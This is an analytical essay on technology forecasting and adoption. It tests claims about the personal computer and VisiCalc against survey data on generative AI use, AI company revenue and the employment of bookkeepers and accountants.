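People rarely quote Olsen's forecast about business. His supposed remark that there was "no reason for any individual to have a computer in their home" is far better known. People usually say he made it at a meeting of the World Future Society in Boston in 1977, and many add that Time magazine printed it that year. Fred Shapiro, who edits a dictionary of quotations, looked for any record of the remark from around 1977 and found none, in Time or elsewhere.

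The remark became famous through *The Experts Speak*, a 1984 collection of mistaken predictions by Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky. O'Toole checked their footnote, which cites a 1982 interview with David Ahl, a former DEC employee. Other researchers found a citation from July 1982 and several in *Creative Computing*, the magazine Ahl founded (O'Toole, 2017). Much of the known evidence therefore comes from Ahl, who had a grievance.

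On 17 May 1974, Ahl asked DEC's operations committee to develop two small computers, each for a single user. In *Dave tells Ahl* (Anderson, 1984), he recalls that the engineers loved the plan, while the salespeople feared it would disrupt their normal business. Olsen, who had to decide, said, "I can't see any reason that anyone would want a computer of his own." Ahl was "devastated" and left the company that July. In fairness to Olsen, Ahl added that Olsen thought people didn't need their own machines because they could use a powerful shared computer through a terminal.

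*Fire in the Valley*, a history of the industry that *Popular Computing* serialised in 1984, describes what seems to be the same meeting. In its account, Olsen says he can see no reason for anyone to want a computer in the home. The famous quotation may be a version of this 1974 remark with a later date, although Olsen could easily have said similar things more than once.

Olsen explained himself in January 2000 to Edgar Schein, who was writing a book about DEC. He called the usual reading ridiculous, because he had kept computers at home almost from the start. He said he had objected to a computer that ran the household in every detail, so that someone who took food from the refrigerator at night would have to tell it. The fact-checking site Snopes accepts his explanation and classes the usual story as a legend.

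Olsen's explanation may deserve less credit, since he was speaking more than twenty years later and had a reputation to defend. His examples of home computing were also mostly of shared computers: his wife played Scrabble on time-sharing machines, and his son connected DEC's computers to MIT's. That fits well with Ahl's account. Olsen seems to have had no objection to computing at home but to have doubted that people needed their own machines. This was a serious mistake for the head of a computer company, but less absurd than the quotation makes it seem.

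### What the enthusiasts expected

In July 1979, three months before VisiCalc went on sale, the analyst Benjamin Rosen wrote about it in Morgan Stanley's electronics newsletter. He complained that professionals could find very little software that was practical, useful, universal and reliable. In a passage Boyd quotes, he wrote that VisiCalc "could some day" be the tail that wagged the dog, meaning that people would buy a personal computer to get the software.

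Rosen's prediction is much better evidence than the Olsen quotation because it has a date and a known author, and it gives a clear mechanism in which software drives sales of the hardware. It came true quickly. By December 1980, analysts were telling Business Week that VisiCalc had directly led to the sale of perhaps 20,000 Apple computers, about 15% of the Apple IIs sold by then. But Rosen wrote "could some day", so no outcome would have proved him wrong. He later helped finance Lotus, whose 1-2-3 replaced VisiCalc, so he profited from being right about spreadsheets without having to predict which one would win.

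The people who made VisiCalc were less sure. Fylstra remembers that he, Bricklin and Frankston sometimes told each other that everyone with a personal computer would want the program, and at other times thought it was so general that nobody would see how to use it. Early in 1979 Fylstra's company demonstrated VisiCalc to Apple's chairman, Mike Markkula, starting with a spreadsheet that balanced a chequebook. Markkula took it for a chequebook program and brought out one he had written himself. In the Computer History Museum's *PC Software Workshop* (2004), Fylstra says none of the three fully foresaw how important VisiCalc would be.

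Fylstra had made bolder predictions about computers in general. At business school he talked so much about everyone having a computer at work, and later at home, that in 1978 his classmates gave him a joke prize, the "Dan Fylstra Computerized Universe Award". He turned out to be right, which is probably why people still know about the prize.

### Products that did fail

People collect quotations from sceptics who were wrong about the telephone or the personal computer, but seldom from those who were right about a product that then disappeared. In 1969, for example, Honeywell offered a Kitchen Computer as a luxury gift for more than $10,000. According to the encyclopedia article *home computer*, nobody bought one.

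Experts have also praised products that failed. When VisiCorp demonstrated VisiOn, its windows-and-mouse system, at the Comdex trade show in late 1982, some visitors had to be told they were not watching a film. Bill Gates speculated that the personal computer on the stand was only a terminal for a larger machine. Some journalists wrote that VisiOn would mean the end of operating systems. VisiOn sold so slowly after its release that VisiCorp sold the source code to another company in mid-1984 and cut the price from $495 to $99 the following February.

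Videotex was a larger failure. It brought pages of news, shopping and banking to home screens over telephone lines. In a 1982 study for the US National Science Foundation, the Institute for the Future predicted that about 40% of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century. The newspaper company Knight-Ridder launched its Viewtron service in Florida in October 1983 and closed it in March 1986, with about 20,000 subscribers and losses of about $50 million.

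Yet in August 2000 the Census Bureau found that 41.5% of American households had Internet access. The Institute predicted almost exactly how many households would get news and shop through a screen, but was wrong about the technology they would use. VisiOn is similar, since windows and a mouse became standard on personal computers within about ten years. Whether these forecasts were correct depends on whether they were about a use or a product. The product matters a great deal to a company deciding what to buy or build.

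The metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets, is a recent example. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to show its commitment to the idea, which sceptics called a gimmick from the beginning. In February 2022 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2026 a quarter of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse. That October the Wall Street Journal reported, citing internal documents, that Meta's main virtual world had fewer than 200,000 monthly users. The Meta division responsible lost about $58 billion from 2021 to 2024.

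Generative AI already has failures of its own. In April 2024 the start-up Humane began shipping the AI Pin, a $699 badge that answered spoken questions. Reviewers found it slow and unreliable, and one called it the worst product he had ever reviewed. In February 2025 Humane sold most of its assets to HP for $116 million and switched the pins off. The fact that people had also laughed at the Apple II would not have helped anyone in 2024 decide whether to buy the pin.

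### How often technology forecasts come true

A few researchers have avoided picking examples by scoring a whole list of old forecasts. The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute named one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. The list included pocket telephones, human hibernation for short periods, artificial moons to light large areas at night, and home computers to "run" the household. Olsen later said he had been mocking this last idea.

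Richard Albright scored the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), using a panel that judged that fewer than half of the innovations had appeared by 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than 50% in every other field. Albright argued that this was because the cost of computing, storage and transmission had fallen steadily for decades, so a forecaster who assumed the trend would continue was usually right.

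Kahn and Wiener predicted only that certain things would become possible and come into use, not which company or product would succeed, or when within 33 years, so that result supports optimists about AI less than it seems to. More exact forecasts have done worse, even in computing. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published detailed predictions for 2019, most of them about computers. In 2020 the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to judge about a hundred of them. The volunteers rated roughly a quarter as true or partly true, and more than half as plainly false.

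Every year Gartner publishes a chart of emerging technologies that people are excited about. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany went through the charts since 2000 and counted more than 200 technologies. More than 50 of them appeared for a single year and never returned. This shows how many promising technologies people have forgotten, but it is not a failure rate, because some of those that disappeared may have merged into others or changed their names.

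### What it means to be called a toy

Suppose someone defends a new technology by pointing out that critics once called the personal computer a toy. We can use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to work out how strongly that point supports the technology. The numbers in this example are invented.

Out of 100 new platforms, 10 succeed and 90 fail. Critics called 8 of the 10 successes toys, but they also called 70 of the 90 failures toys.

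| | Called a toy | Not called a toy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Failed | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Being called a toy barely changes a new platform's chance of success, which is 10% before considering what critics say. Bayes' rule multiplies that 10% by the share of successful platforms that critics called toys, then divides by the share of all platforms they called toys, which gives 0.80 × 0.10 ÷ 0.78 = 0.103. The first column of the table shows the same result, where 8 of the 78 platforms called toys succeeded.

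In the top row, critics dismissed 8 out of 10 successes as toys. To judge whether dismissal is a good sign, a reader needs to know how often things called toys succeed. People who read only about famous successes see just the top row, so they may mistake the 80% for that figure.

Dismissal is informative only when critics dismiss future successes and future failures at different rates. If they had called just 3 of the 10 successes toys, and still 70 of the 90 failures, a platform they called a toy would have a 3 in 73 chance of succeeding, or about 4%, and it would be sensible to listen to them. If they had called 8 successes but only 30 failures toys, the chance would be 8 in 38, or about 21%, and their dismissal would be a reason to invest.

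Nobody has the real numbers. To get them, a researcher would have to list platforms before their fates were known, record what people said about each, and wait. Separating the objections would also help, because some are probably much more informative than "toy". Suppose the objection is that most people who try the product soon stop using it, and this was true of 1 of the 10 successes and 60 of the 90 failures. A platform with that problem would have a 1 in 61 chance of succeeding, or less than 2%. A complaint about price should count for less if the price is falling fast, as the price of memory was when Bricklin was designing VisiCalc.

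### Six claims about generative AI

Most predictions about AI in business are too vague to score. The six below each give a time period and an outcome that can be checked. Three are sceptical and three enthusiastic, but they are well-known claims rather than a random sample, so the results cannot show which side is generally better at forecasting.

| Date | Claim | Side | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
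| October 2023 | Gartner: by 2026, more than 80% of enterprises will have used generative AI models or deployed applications built on them | Enthusiastic | Probably right for large companies |
| July 2024 | Gartner: companies will abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the trial stage by the end of 2025 | Sceptical | Probably right |
| August 2024 | Gary Marcus: the generative AI bubble will probably collapse financially before the end of the year | Sceptical | Wrong |
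| January 2025 | Gary Marcus: AI agents will be far from reliable throughout 2025, except perhaps for very narrow uses | Sceptical | Mostly right, for that year |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman: in 2025 the first agents may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce | Enthusiastic | Half right |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei: AI will be writing 90% of code within three to six months | Enthusiastic | Wrong for the industry as a whole |

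Gartner appears on both sides, but its two claims are compatible, because a company that tries ten projects and abandons four has still used generative AI. In a McKinsey survey from the summer of 2025, 79% of respondents said their organisations already used generative AI regularly in at least one part of the business. The respondents came disproportionately from large companies, and the figure would be much lower for all firms. As for abandoned projects, S&P Global found in a 2025 survey that the average company had scrapped 46% of its AI trials before putting them to use, though the survey covered AI of every kind.

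Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, predicted a financial collapse by a specific date and was soon proved wrong. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and five months later it announced a round of up to $40 billion at nearly twice that valuation. A collapse could still come, but it would be later than he predicted.

He was more accurate about agents. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI tested agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis, and the best agent completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. Programming was the big exception, and it is not a very narrow use. His claim also covered only one year, and it would have been a poor guide to what followed, because agents were in wide use by 2026.

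Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that agents may start doing real work in 2025 and materially change the output of companies. Agents did start doing real work that year, mostly for programmers, but there is little sign that they materially changed the output of companies in general. Altman had hedged his prediction with "may", as Rosen had with "could some day".

Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude. His six months ended in September 2025. The following month he said that AI was writing 90% of the code within Anthropic and at some of its customers, but Google, which had an incentive to report a high figure, put its own share at about half. The share has kept rising since, so he was more wrong about the timing than the direction. Anthropic was an unusually bad basis for a forecast because its programmers had early access to the newest models and worked on little else.

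## How fast people took up each technology, and for what

In October 1984, five years after VisiCalc went on sale, about 25% of employed adults in a national US Census Bureau survey said they used a computer at work. Forty years later, three economists asked American workers almost the same question about generative AI, and about 27% said yes. Generative AI is probably spreading at least as fast as the personal computer did, as people often conclude from this comparison. But the 1984 figure covers much more than personal computers, and trying a chatbot costs far less than buying a machine.

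### The same question, forty years apart

For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 online. They modelled their survey on the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that the government uses to measure unemployment. They combined the August and November 2024 rounds, for a total of more than 10,000 respondents.

The 1984 interviewers asked whether each person "directly" used a computer at work. The economists first explained what generative AI was, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They left out "directly", as the government had done in its later computer surveys. About a quarter of respondents had never heard of generative AI and skipped the remaining questions.

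People who answer online surveys for money may be unusually comfortable with technology. To check, the economists added their questions to a second online survey, run by other researchers, and got nearly the same result for use at work. They also compared their figures with a Pew Research Center survey that chose people by postal address and included some without Internet access. In February 2024 Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT. The economists found 29% later that year, so their sample does not seem to have a much larger share of enthusiasts than the population.

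Many of the same groups took up both technologies early.

| Group | Used a computer at work, 1984 | Used generative AI at work, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No bachelor's degree | 20% | 18% |
| Bachelor's degree | 43% | 36% |
| Graduate degree | 42% | 41% |
| Aged 30–39 | 30% | 31% |
| Aged 50–64 | 19% | 18% |
| Men | 22% | 29% |
| Women | 30% | 24% |

Occupations that used computers heavily in 1984 also tended to use generative AI heavily in 2024, with a correlation of 0.66 (1 would be a perfect match). But computer use was more concentrated. In three of the twelve occupational groups, more than half the workers used computers in 1984, while in two groups fewer than 10% did. The share of workers using generative AI was between 15% and 50% in every group, and was highest in computing, management, and business and finance.

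Gender is the exception. In *Computer Use in the United States*, the Census Bureau's report on the 1984 survey, Kominski (1988) found that 45% of working women had technical, sales or administrative support jobs, compared with 19% of working men. Those jobs included secretaries and clerks, who used computers a great deal. In finance, insurance and real estate, whose workers included bank tellers and data keyers, 60% of women and 44% of men used a computer at work.

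Men use generative AI more than women do, and not only in the United States. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026) describes a study of 18,000 Danish workers in which women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to use ChatGPT for work. Among 595 business students in Norway, women were more likely than men to regard using AI as cheating and to give up if it did not help the first time. The gender gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for these attitudes.

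### Two versions of the result

All the 2024 figures above come from the February 2025 revision of the working paper. The version that *Management Science* published in 2026 has higher estimates for the same period.

| Late 2024 | Working paper, February 2025 | Journal version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI at all | 40% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 23% | 27% |
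| Workers who used it every workday | 9% | 10% |
| Share of all work hours in which people used it | 1–5% | 1–7% |
| Speed at work, compared with the personal computer | "as fast as" | "faster than" |

Both versions of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* report a figure of 27%, but it means different things in each. In the working paper, it is the share of workers who said they used generative AI for their job, including those who had not used it that week. This is the figure to compare with the 25% who used a computer for their job in 1984, which also includes people who rarely did so. In the journal version, 27% is the share who had used generative AI for work in the past week, so it is not comparable with the 1984 figure.

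The like-for-like figure also rose. Vistage, a membership organisation for business leaders, reports from the revised data that 33% of workers used generative AI for their job in August 2024. That is well above 25%, so "faster than" describes the revised data better. The economists changed their wording later. The October 2025 revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* had the new figures for weekly and daily use but still described adoption at work as "as fast as" the personal computer's.

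### What counted as a computer in 1984

The 1984 figure, which the economists call adoption of the personal computer, comes from questions about computers in general. Interviewers told people that the questions covered "hands-on" use of computers with typewriter-like keyboards, but not hand-held computers or games machines. The word "directly" was meant to exclude people such as a manager who received printouts every day but never touched a keyboard. The instructions did not exclude a bank teller typing at a terminal connected to a mainframe.

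In 1989 the government explicitly told interviewers that the computer could be a personal computer, a minicomputer or a mainframe, according to a memorandum quoted in Krueger (1991), *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*.

Krueger also reproduces figures from the research firm Gartner that give a rough idea of how many of the 1984 users had personal computers. Gartner surveyed workplaces of nine sizes, and in the size group with the highest share, 8.5% of white-collar workers had a personal computer in 1984. Among all white-collar workers, 33% told government interviewers that they used a computer at work. So at most about a quarter of those users had a personal computer, unless many people were sharing machines.

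White-collar workers were about two-thirds of the workforce, so no more than about 6% of all workers had a personal computer on their office desk. If two people shared each machine, the figure would be nearer 12%, still less than half of the 25% in the comparison. Gartner's figures for 1989 ranged from 26% to 40% of white-collar workers, depending on workplace size, or roughly 18% to 28% of all workers. By this estimate, personal computers took until about 1989 to reach the share of workers that generative AI reached in two years.

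The working paper's comparison therefore overstates the personal computer's success. It is also weaker evidence about VisiCalc than it seems, because a computer user in 1984 was more likely to be entering data at a terminal than planning a budget on an Apple II.

### When to start counting

To compare speeds, the economists also had to choose a starting date for each technology. They chose the launch of the IBM PC in August 1981 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, partly by asking ChatGPT for the first mass-market product of each kind. They defend the IBM PC as the first computer to sell more than a million units, but acknowledge in a footnote that counting from 1977, when the Apple II and its rivals came out, would make computer adoption look slower.

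The U.S. Census Bureau also gave different dates for the introduction of personal computers. *Who Uses Computers?* (1988) said microcomputers were introduced in the early 1970s. *The Growing Use of Computers* (1991) said the small personal computer had been introduced "nearly ten years" earlier, or about 1981.

The starting date for generative AI is also a matter of choice. In June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, OpenAI began letting selected outside developers build products on GPT-3, an earlier language model. Few people had heard of it, but the same was true of the Altair in 1975. The table uses the working paper's figures and divides each adoption rate by the time since the starting date. This is crude, because adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up, but it shows how much the results depend on the starting date.

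| Starting date | Time until the survey | Share using it at work | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computers, October 1984** | | | |
| Altair 8800, January 1975 | 9 years 9 months | 25% | 2.5 |
| Apple II, June 1977 | 7 years 4 months | 25% | 3.4 |
| VisiCalc, October 1979 | 5 years | 25% | 4.9 |
| IBM PC, August 1981 | 3 years 2 months | 25% | 7.8 |
| **Generative AI, November 2024** | | | |
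| GPT-3, June 2020 | 4 years 5 months | 27% | 6.0 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 2 years | 27% | 13 |

People adopted generative AI more slowly than computers only if we use the latest starting date for computers and the earliest for generative AI. Even then, the revised figure of 33% for August 2024 would make the two about equal. If we match GPT-3 with the Altair, or ChatGPT with the Apple II or the IBM PC, people clearly adopted generative AI faster.

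In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report a later survey, carried out in January and February 2026 in the United States and six European countries. ChatGPT was then three years and two months old. They found that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their job, compared with the 25% who had used computers of any kind in October 1984, when the IBM PC was the same age. The new survey used a different online panel and included people up to the age of 67, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 18 points.

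In the six European countries the average was 32%, ranging from 26% in Italy to 36% in the UK. Differences in the kinds of jobs, industries and firms explained a large part of the gap with the United States. Those differences, together with whether employers encouraged staff to use AI, explained nearly all of it. Workers whose employers provided AI tools were also more likely to use them, but training made no clear difference. These are correlations, and employers may encourage AI use most where it is already useful.

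Computers took much longer to reach half the workforce. Kominski and Newburger (1999), in *Access Denied*, found that the share of workers using a computer at work rose from about a quarter in 1984 to about half in 1997. If the surveys that show continued growth are right, the share using generative AI at work had risen most of the way from a quarter to half by 2026.

### What a free trial does to the numbers

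A technology can have a high adoption rate without being very useful to the people who adopt it, because the rate also depends on the cost of starting. An office computer often cost thousands of dollars in 1984, while people could start using ChatGPT for free in 2024.

In a hypothetical office of 100 workers, a new tool would save 5 workers $5,000 each in a year, 25 workers $200 each, and 40 workers $10 each, and would be useless to the other 30. If the tool needs a $3,000 machine, only the first 5 workers will have a good reason to get one in the first year, and the adoption rate will be 5%. If the tool is free, 70 will have a reason to use it. The adoption rate will be fourteen times as high, but the total saving, before the cost of the machines, will rise only from $25,000 to $30,400.

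Use at home shows the same effect. In 2024, 34% of adults used generative AI outside work, according to the working paper, while about 5% used a computer at home in 1984. Price was an obstacle in 1984. Kominski found a computer in 23% of households with incomes of $50,000 or more, but in fewer than 2% of those with incomes under $10,000.

In 1984, only 53% of adults who had a computer at home said they used it, according to a Census Bureau press release.

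In 1984 employers had usually bought the computers used at work, and a bank teller had little choice about using one. Many workers, by contrast, started using generative AI on their own. The Census Bureau's survey of businesses found that only 5.4% of American firms were using it in February 2024, a few months before about a quarter of workers said they did. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, the head of the online storage company Box, who remembers employees in the early 2010s signing up for Box themselves because they disliked their company's own software. The managers who ordered personal computers as "electronic typewriters" in 1980 did much the same, although someone had to approve the purchase.

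Part of the gap between workers' and firms' reported AI use comes from how the surveys define use. The Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and in 2025 only 7% said yes. European statisticians also ask about other purposes, such as administration or marketing. Bick and colleagues found that about five times as many European firms used AI for some business purpose as used it in production. The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, but the researchers think the new question still misses some use.

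Time spent is a better guide to usefulness than the number of people who have tried something. In November 2024 the economists asked workers on how many days they had used generative AI in the past week, and for how long. They then calculated the least and most time each answer could mean. For example, someone who worked 40 hours over five days might have reported using it on more than one day but not every day, for 15 minutes to an hour each day. That could mean anything from 15 minutes on two days, or 1.3% of their working hours, to an hour on four days, or 10%. Across all workers, including those who never used it, the economists estimated that people used generative AI in 1.3% to 5.4% of working hours.

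No similar figure exists for 1984, because the interviewers did not ask how much people used computers at work. Many clerks probably spent most of the day at a keyboard. Generative AI could therefore have reached more workers than computers had in 1984 while taking up much less of their time.

### Use in 2026

By May 2026, 62% of American adults used generative AI at work or in their personal lives, according to *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's regularly updated collection of survey results. The St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) put the share at 54.6% in August 2025, ten percentage points higher than a year earlier.

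Nearly 90% of those users said they used it every week, but only about a quarter, or about 15% of adults, used it every day. The share of users who use it daily has hardly changed since late 2024, when it was 23% according to the working paper's figures. Generative AI has gained many new users, but these surveys show little sign that a typical user has come to depend on it every day.

Surveys conflict on whether use of generative AI at work is still rising. The polling firm Gallup and the economists who made the original comparison both found it rising towards 50% of workers, while researchers led by Jonathan Hartley found that it had fallen. The surveys differ in how they choose people and word their questions, so the fall may not be real, but it is a reason not to treat 50% as settled.

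All these surveys also depend on people knowing that they are using AI. People may not count the AI summary at the top of a Google search or a language model added to their accounting software. The 1984 survey had a similar limit, but the government chose it by leaving out managers who used printouts.

Executives expect AI use to grow less than the surveys of workers might suggest. Between May and July 2026, researchers asked senior executives in seven countries what AI their firms used and expected to use in three years. Firms in most countries expected to use generative AI less, with the largest falls in the United States, the UK and Germany. They expected to use more of every other kind of AI, especially machine learning for processing data, and robots and autonomous vehicles. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some.

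The expected fall is hard to interpret. Some executives may have been disappointed by chatbots, and others may not count the agents they plan to use as generative AI. Executives also have no particular record of accurately forecasting their own use of a new technology. The share of American workplaces with personal computers rose from under 10% in 1984 to over 35% in 1989, while many data-processing managers were still trying to control who could have one.

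### Looking for a killer application

If generative AI already has an equivalent of VisiCalc, it ought to show up in surveys of what people use AI for.

The 1984 survey does little to show what such a program looks like in the data, because interviewers asked adults what they did with computers at home but not at work, and the list of answers had no category for spreadsheets. Five years after VisiCalc, the most common answer, from 59% of users, was learning to use the computer. Video games came next with 45%, then household records with 40%, work for a job or business with 37%, and word processing with 33%.

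In 2024 Bick, Blandin and Deming asked people who used generative AI at work to rank the tasks in which it had helped them most. About 40% put writing in their top two. Administrative tasks followed at 26%, then translating, interpreting or summarising at 23%, and searching for facts at 18%. Programming was in the top two for 13%, a large share given how few workers program.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) went into much more detail in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* They ran four rounds of their survey between August 2025 and May 2026, with about 5,000 people in each. Nobody can answer questions about thousands of tasks, so they first asked for each worker's occupation and then looked up its ten most important tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs. Workers marked the tasks they regularly did, and then the ones for which they used generative AI.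 From these answers, the researchers could calculate the share of people doing each task who used AI for it.

They call the result "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers used generative AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% used it in only one out of six. Among individual tasks, only two out of five had an adoption rate above 20%, and none had a rate above 70%. Even among people doing nearly the same work, some used generative AI and others did not.

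This counts against the idea that generative AI already has a use that is indispensable to everyone in some line of work. But requiring 70% adoption before calling something a killer application would be too strict. Personal Software sold fewer than 8,000 copies of VisiCalc in its first six months, when far more than 8,000 Americans were preparing budgets. A survey of budgeting in early 1980 would have found almost nobody using a spreadsheet on a personal computer, although people were already buying Apple IIs to run VisiCalc. A killer application has to be worth paying for to some group, and a task's adoption rate does not show whether it is.

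Adoption of generative AI was highest in management and the professions, particularly in business, finance and computing. It was lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve manual work or dealing directly with people. Clerical and administrative workers used it less than researchers had predicted from the content of their jobs. The paper suggests that some of these workers may have limited technical skills, and that rules on compliance and data privacy may hold others back. In 1984 clerical workers were among the heaviest users of computers, but their employers chose the computers for them.

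In the survey, people with more experience of generative AI used it for more tasks. Those whose jobs included a task for which AI was popular were also more likely to use it for their other tasks. The authors think people may learn to use AI for one purpose with an obvious benefit, and then need little effort to try it on something else. If so, a killer application could matter mainly because it gets people to start using the technology. A business that bought an Apple II for VisiCalc, for example, could later use the same machine for letters or accounts.

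### Why chat logs look different

AI companies can also find out what people do with their products by analysing the conversations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published research that sorts very large numbers of chats into tasks from the same O*NET database. These studies don't rely on people's memories as surveys do, which can make them look like better evidence.

Bick and colleagues compared the three studies with their own survey and found that no two of the four sources agreed closely, with every correlation below 0.4. They blame much of the disagreement on how the companies classify chats. An O*NET task combines an activity with its purpose in a particular job. When a lawyer asks for a clearer version of a clause, the right task is probably drafting legal documents. But the text of the chat usually doesn't show that the user is a lawyer, so software that relies on it alone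 may file the request under editing.

More than 15% of the OpenAI chats fell under the task "Edit written materials or documents", which O*NET lists for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. The studies of chats also put many conversations under designing computer systems and gathering information. As a result, the ten largest tasks accounted for 46% to 61% of all use in the chat data, compared with 22% in the survey.

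Writing is the most common basic activity in both the chat data and the survey. The chat data could easily suggest that editing is generative AI's killer application, while the survey suggests that people in many jobs use it to edit very different things as part of their work. The two interpretations differ on whether to count writing as one use or as hundreds.

Chat logs also leave out people who do not use the product, so they cannot show what share of accountants or teachers have adopted it. They count conversations rather than people, which gives heavy users more weight. The survey is the better source for how many people in a given job use AI, but it misses tasks outside a worker's ten most important ones. Respondents may also forget or exaggerate what they used AI for, whereas the logs record what people typed.

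### Programming

The best candidate for a killer application so far is programming, because companies pay for products that do little else. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude Code had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue, six months after its general release. (Annualised revenue is what a company would take in over a year if it kept earning at its current rate.)

Uptake among individual programmers is less impressive. Imas describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who followed about 100,000 engineers at 500 firms that bought licences for GitHub Copilot or Cursor, two AI programming tools. Eighteen months after a firm bought the licences, only about half of its engineers had started using the tools. Most people who bought VisiCalc presumably meant to use it themselves, whereas these engineers had the tools bought for them by their employers. The engineers who had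 not started using them resemble the adults in 1984 who had a computer at home but didn't use it.

Part of the reason may be that people are given a tool without time to learn it. When one division of Microsoft introduced Copilot, the company's AI assistant, many employees tried it, but daily use soon fell sharply because they had no time set aside to learn and experiment. Use recovered only after managers changed their approach.

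Chen and Stratton finished their paper in January 2026, so the eighteen months they studied came before agents were in wide use. The early tools mostly suggested the next few lines of code, whereas an agent can write and test a whole feature. A study of firms that bought agents in 2026 might find that many more engineers use them. Even then, unless people who do not think of themselves as programmers start using agents for their own work, programming would be a narrower success than the spreadsheet, which people in almost every kind of office learned to use.

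AI companies' total revenue is much larger than what programming tools alone bring in. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune. That was roughly the same as two months earlier, although OpenAI said it was growing rapidly. Many reports in September had put annualised revenue at $70 billion, but Axios later explained that this figure included the full value of sales through partners. Anthropic counts its sales that way, so the two companies' totals are not directly comparable. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

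These sums show that many customers will pay for generative AI, though not yet enough to cover OpenAI's spending. They do not show which uses customers are paying for. Nearly everyone who bought VisiCalc wanted a spreadsheet, so Personal Software could measure that demand by counting copies sold. A ChatGPT subscription covers letters, translations, recipes and computer programs for one price, so even OpenAI cannot tell from its financial accounts which use led a customer to subscribe.

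## What happened to bookkeepers and accountants

People who use the spreadsheet to predict what AI will do to jobs usually say that after 1980 the United States lost about 400,000 jobs for bookkeepers and accounting clerks and gained about 600,000 for accountants. Official statistics broadly support both figures. But total employment also grew a great deal over the same years, and the number of accountants grew only a little faster. The figures also don't show how much of either change came from spreadsheets.

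### Where the two numbers come from

Tim Harford did much to spread the figures. In the *Financial Times* column quoted in *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?*, he says they cover the 35 years after VisiCalc's launch. He repeats them in the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*. Both times he credits Planet Money, National Public Radio's (NPR) economics podcast, which told the story in *Episode 606* (Kestenbaum and Goldstein, 2015).

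Goldstein's *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business* (2015), a shorter version for NPR's news programme, gives no numbers but offers a reason for the gain. Once Allen Sneider, a Boston accountant and VisiCalc's first registered owner, had a computer to do the sums, people began asking him what would happen if they hired more staff or charged less. Goldstein concludes that accountants became more valuable because they could now answer such questions cheaply. This is plausible, but one accountant's experience isn't enough to show why the national total rose.

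The best check on the number of clerks is *Expertise*, by the MIT economists Autor and Thompson (2025). It uses census data and a later government survey, with the same occupational categories throughout, to estimate that the country had 1.62 million bookkeepers and accounting and auditing clerks in 1980 and 1.11 million in 2018. That loss of 510,000 covers a slightly longer period than the 400,000 figure does, so 400,000 is about right.

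Other official counts use different definitions. *Employed full time*, a series in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database, shows only 1.11 million clerks in 2000, but it excludes part-time workers, and many bookkeepers work part-time. Comparing it with the 1980 total would make the whole loss appear to have happened by 2000, eighteen years too early.

The government's monthly household survey counted about 1.1 million accountants in 1983 and about 1.7 million in 2015, which fits the popular figure. But total employment also rose by nearly half, from about 101 million to 149 million, so accountants went from 1.1% of all workers to 1.2%. Clerks fell from about 1.6% of all workers in 1980 to 0.7% in 2018. If they had kept their share, there would have been about 2.5 million clerks in 2018. Relative to the whole workforce, clerks did much worse than the popular figures suggest, and accountants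 did only slightly better than average.

The figures also end at a good time for accountants. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage*, written after the pandemic, cites a Bloomberg analysis that found 340,000 fewer accountants than five years earlier, a loss of more than half the earlier gain. Employers were complaining of a shortage, so the fall does not mean that demand had disappeared. Fewer students were choosing accounting. According to Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter, accounting majors fell from 22% of undergraduate business graduates in 1990 to 14% in 2021, while majors in finance, which relies on spreadsheets at least as heavily, rose from 10% to 16%.

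### What else changed after 1980

Companies had used large computers for payroll and ledgers since the 1950s but kept hiring bookkeepers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1982) listed bookkeepers among the occupations with the largest gains from 1972 to 1980. The number of clerks fell only after small computers reached ordinary offices, which suggests that these computers contributed to the decline, though they also ran programs other than the spreadsheet.

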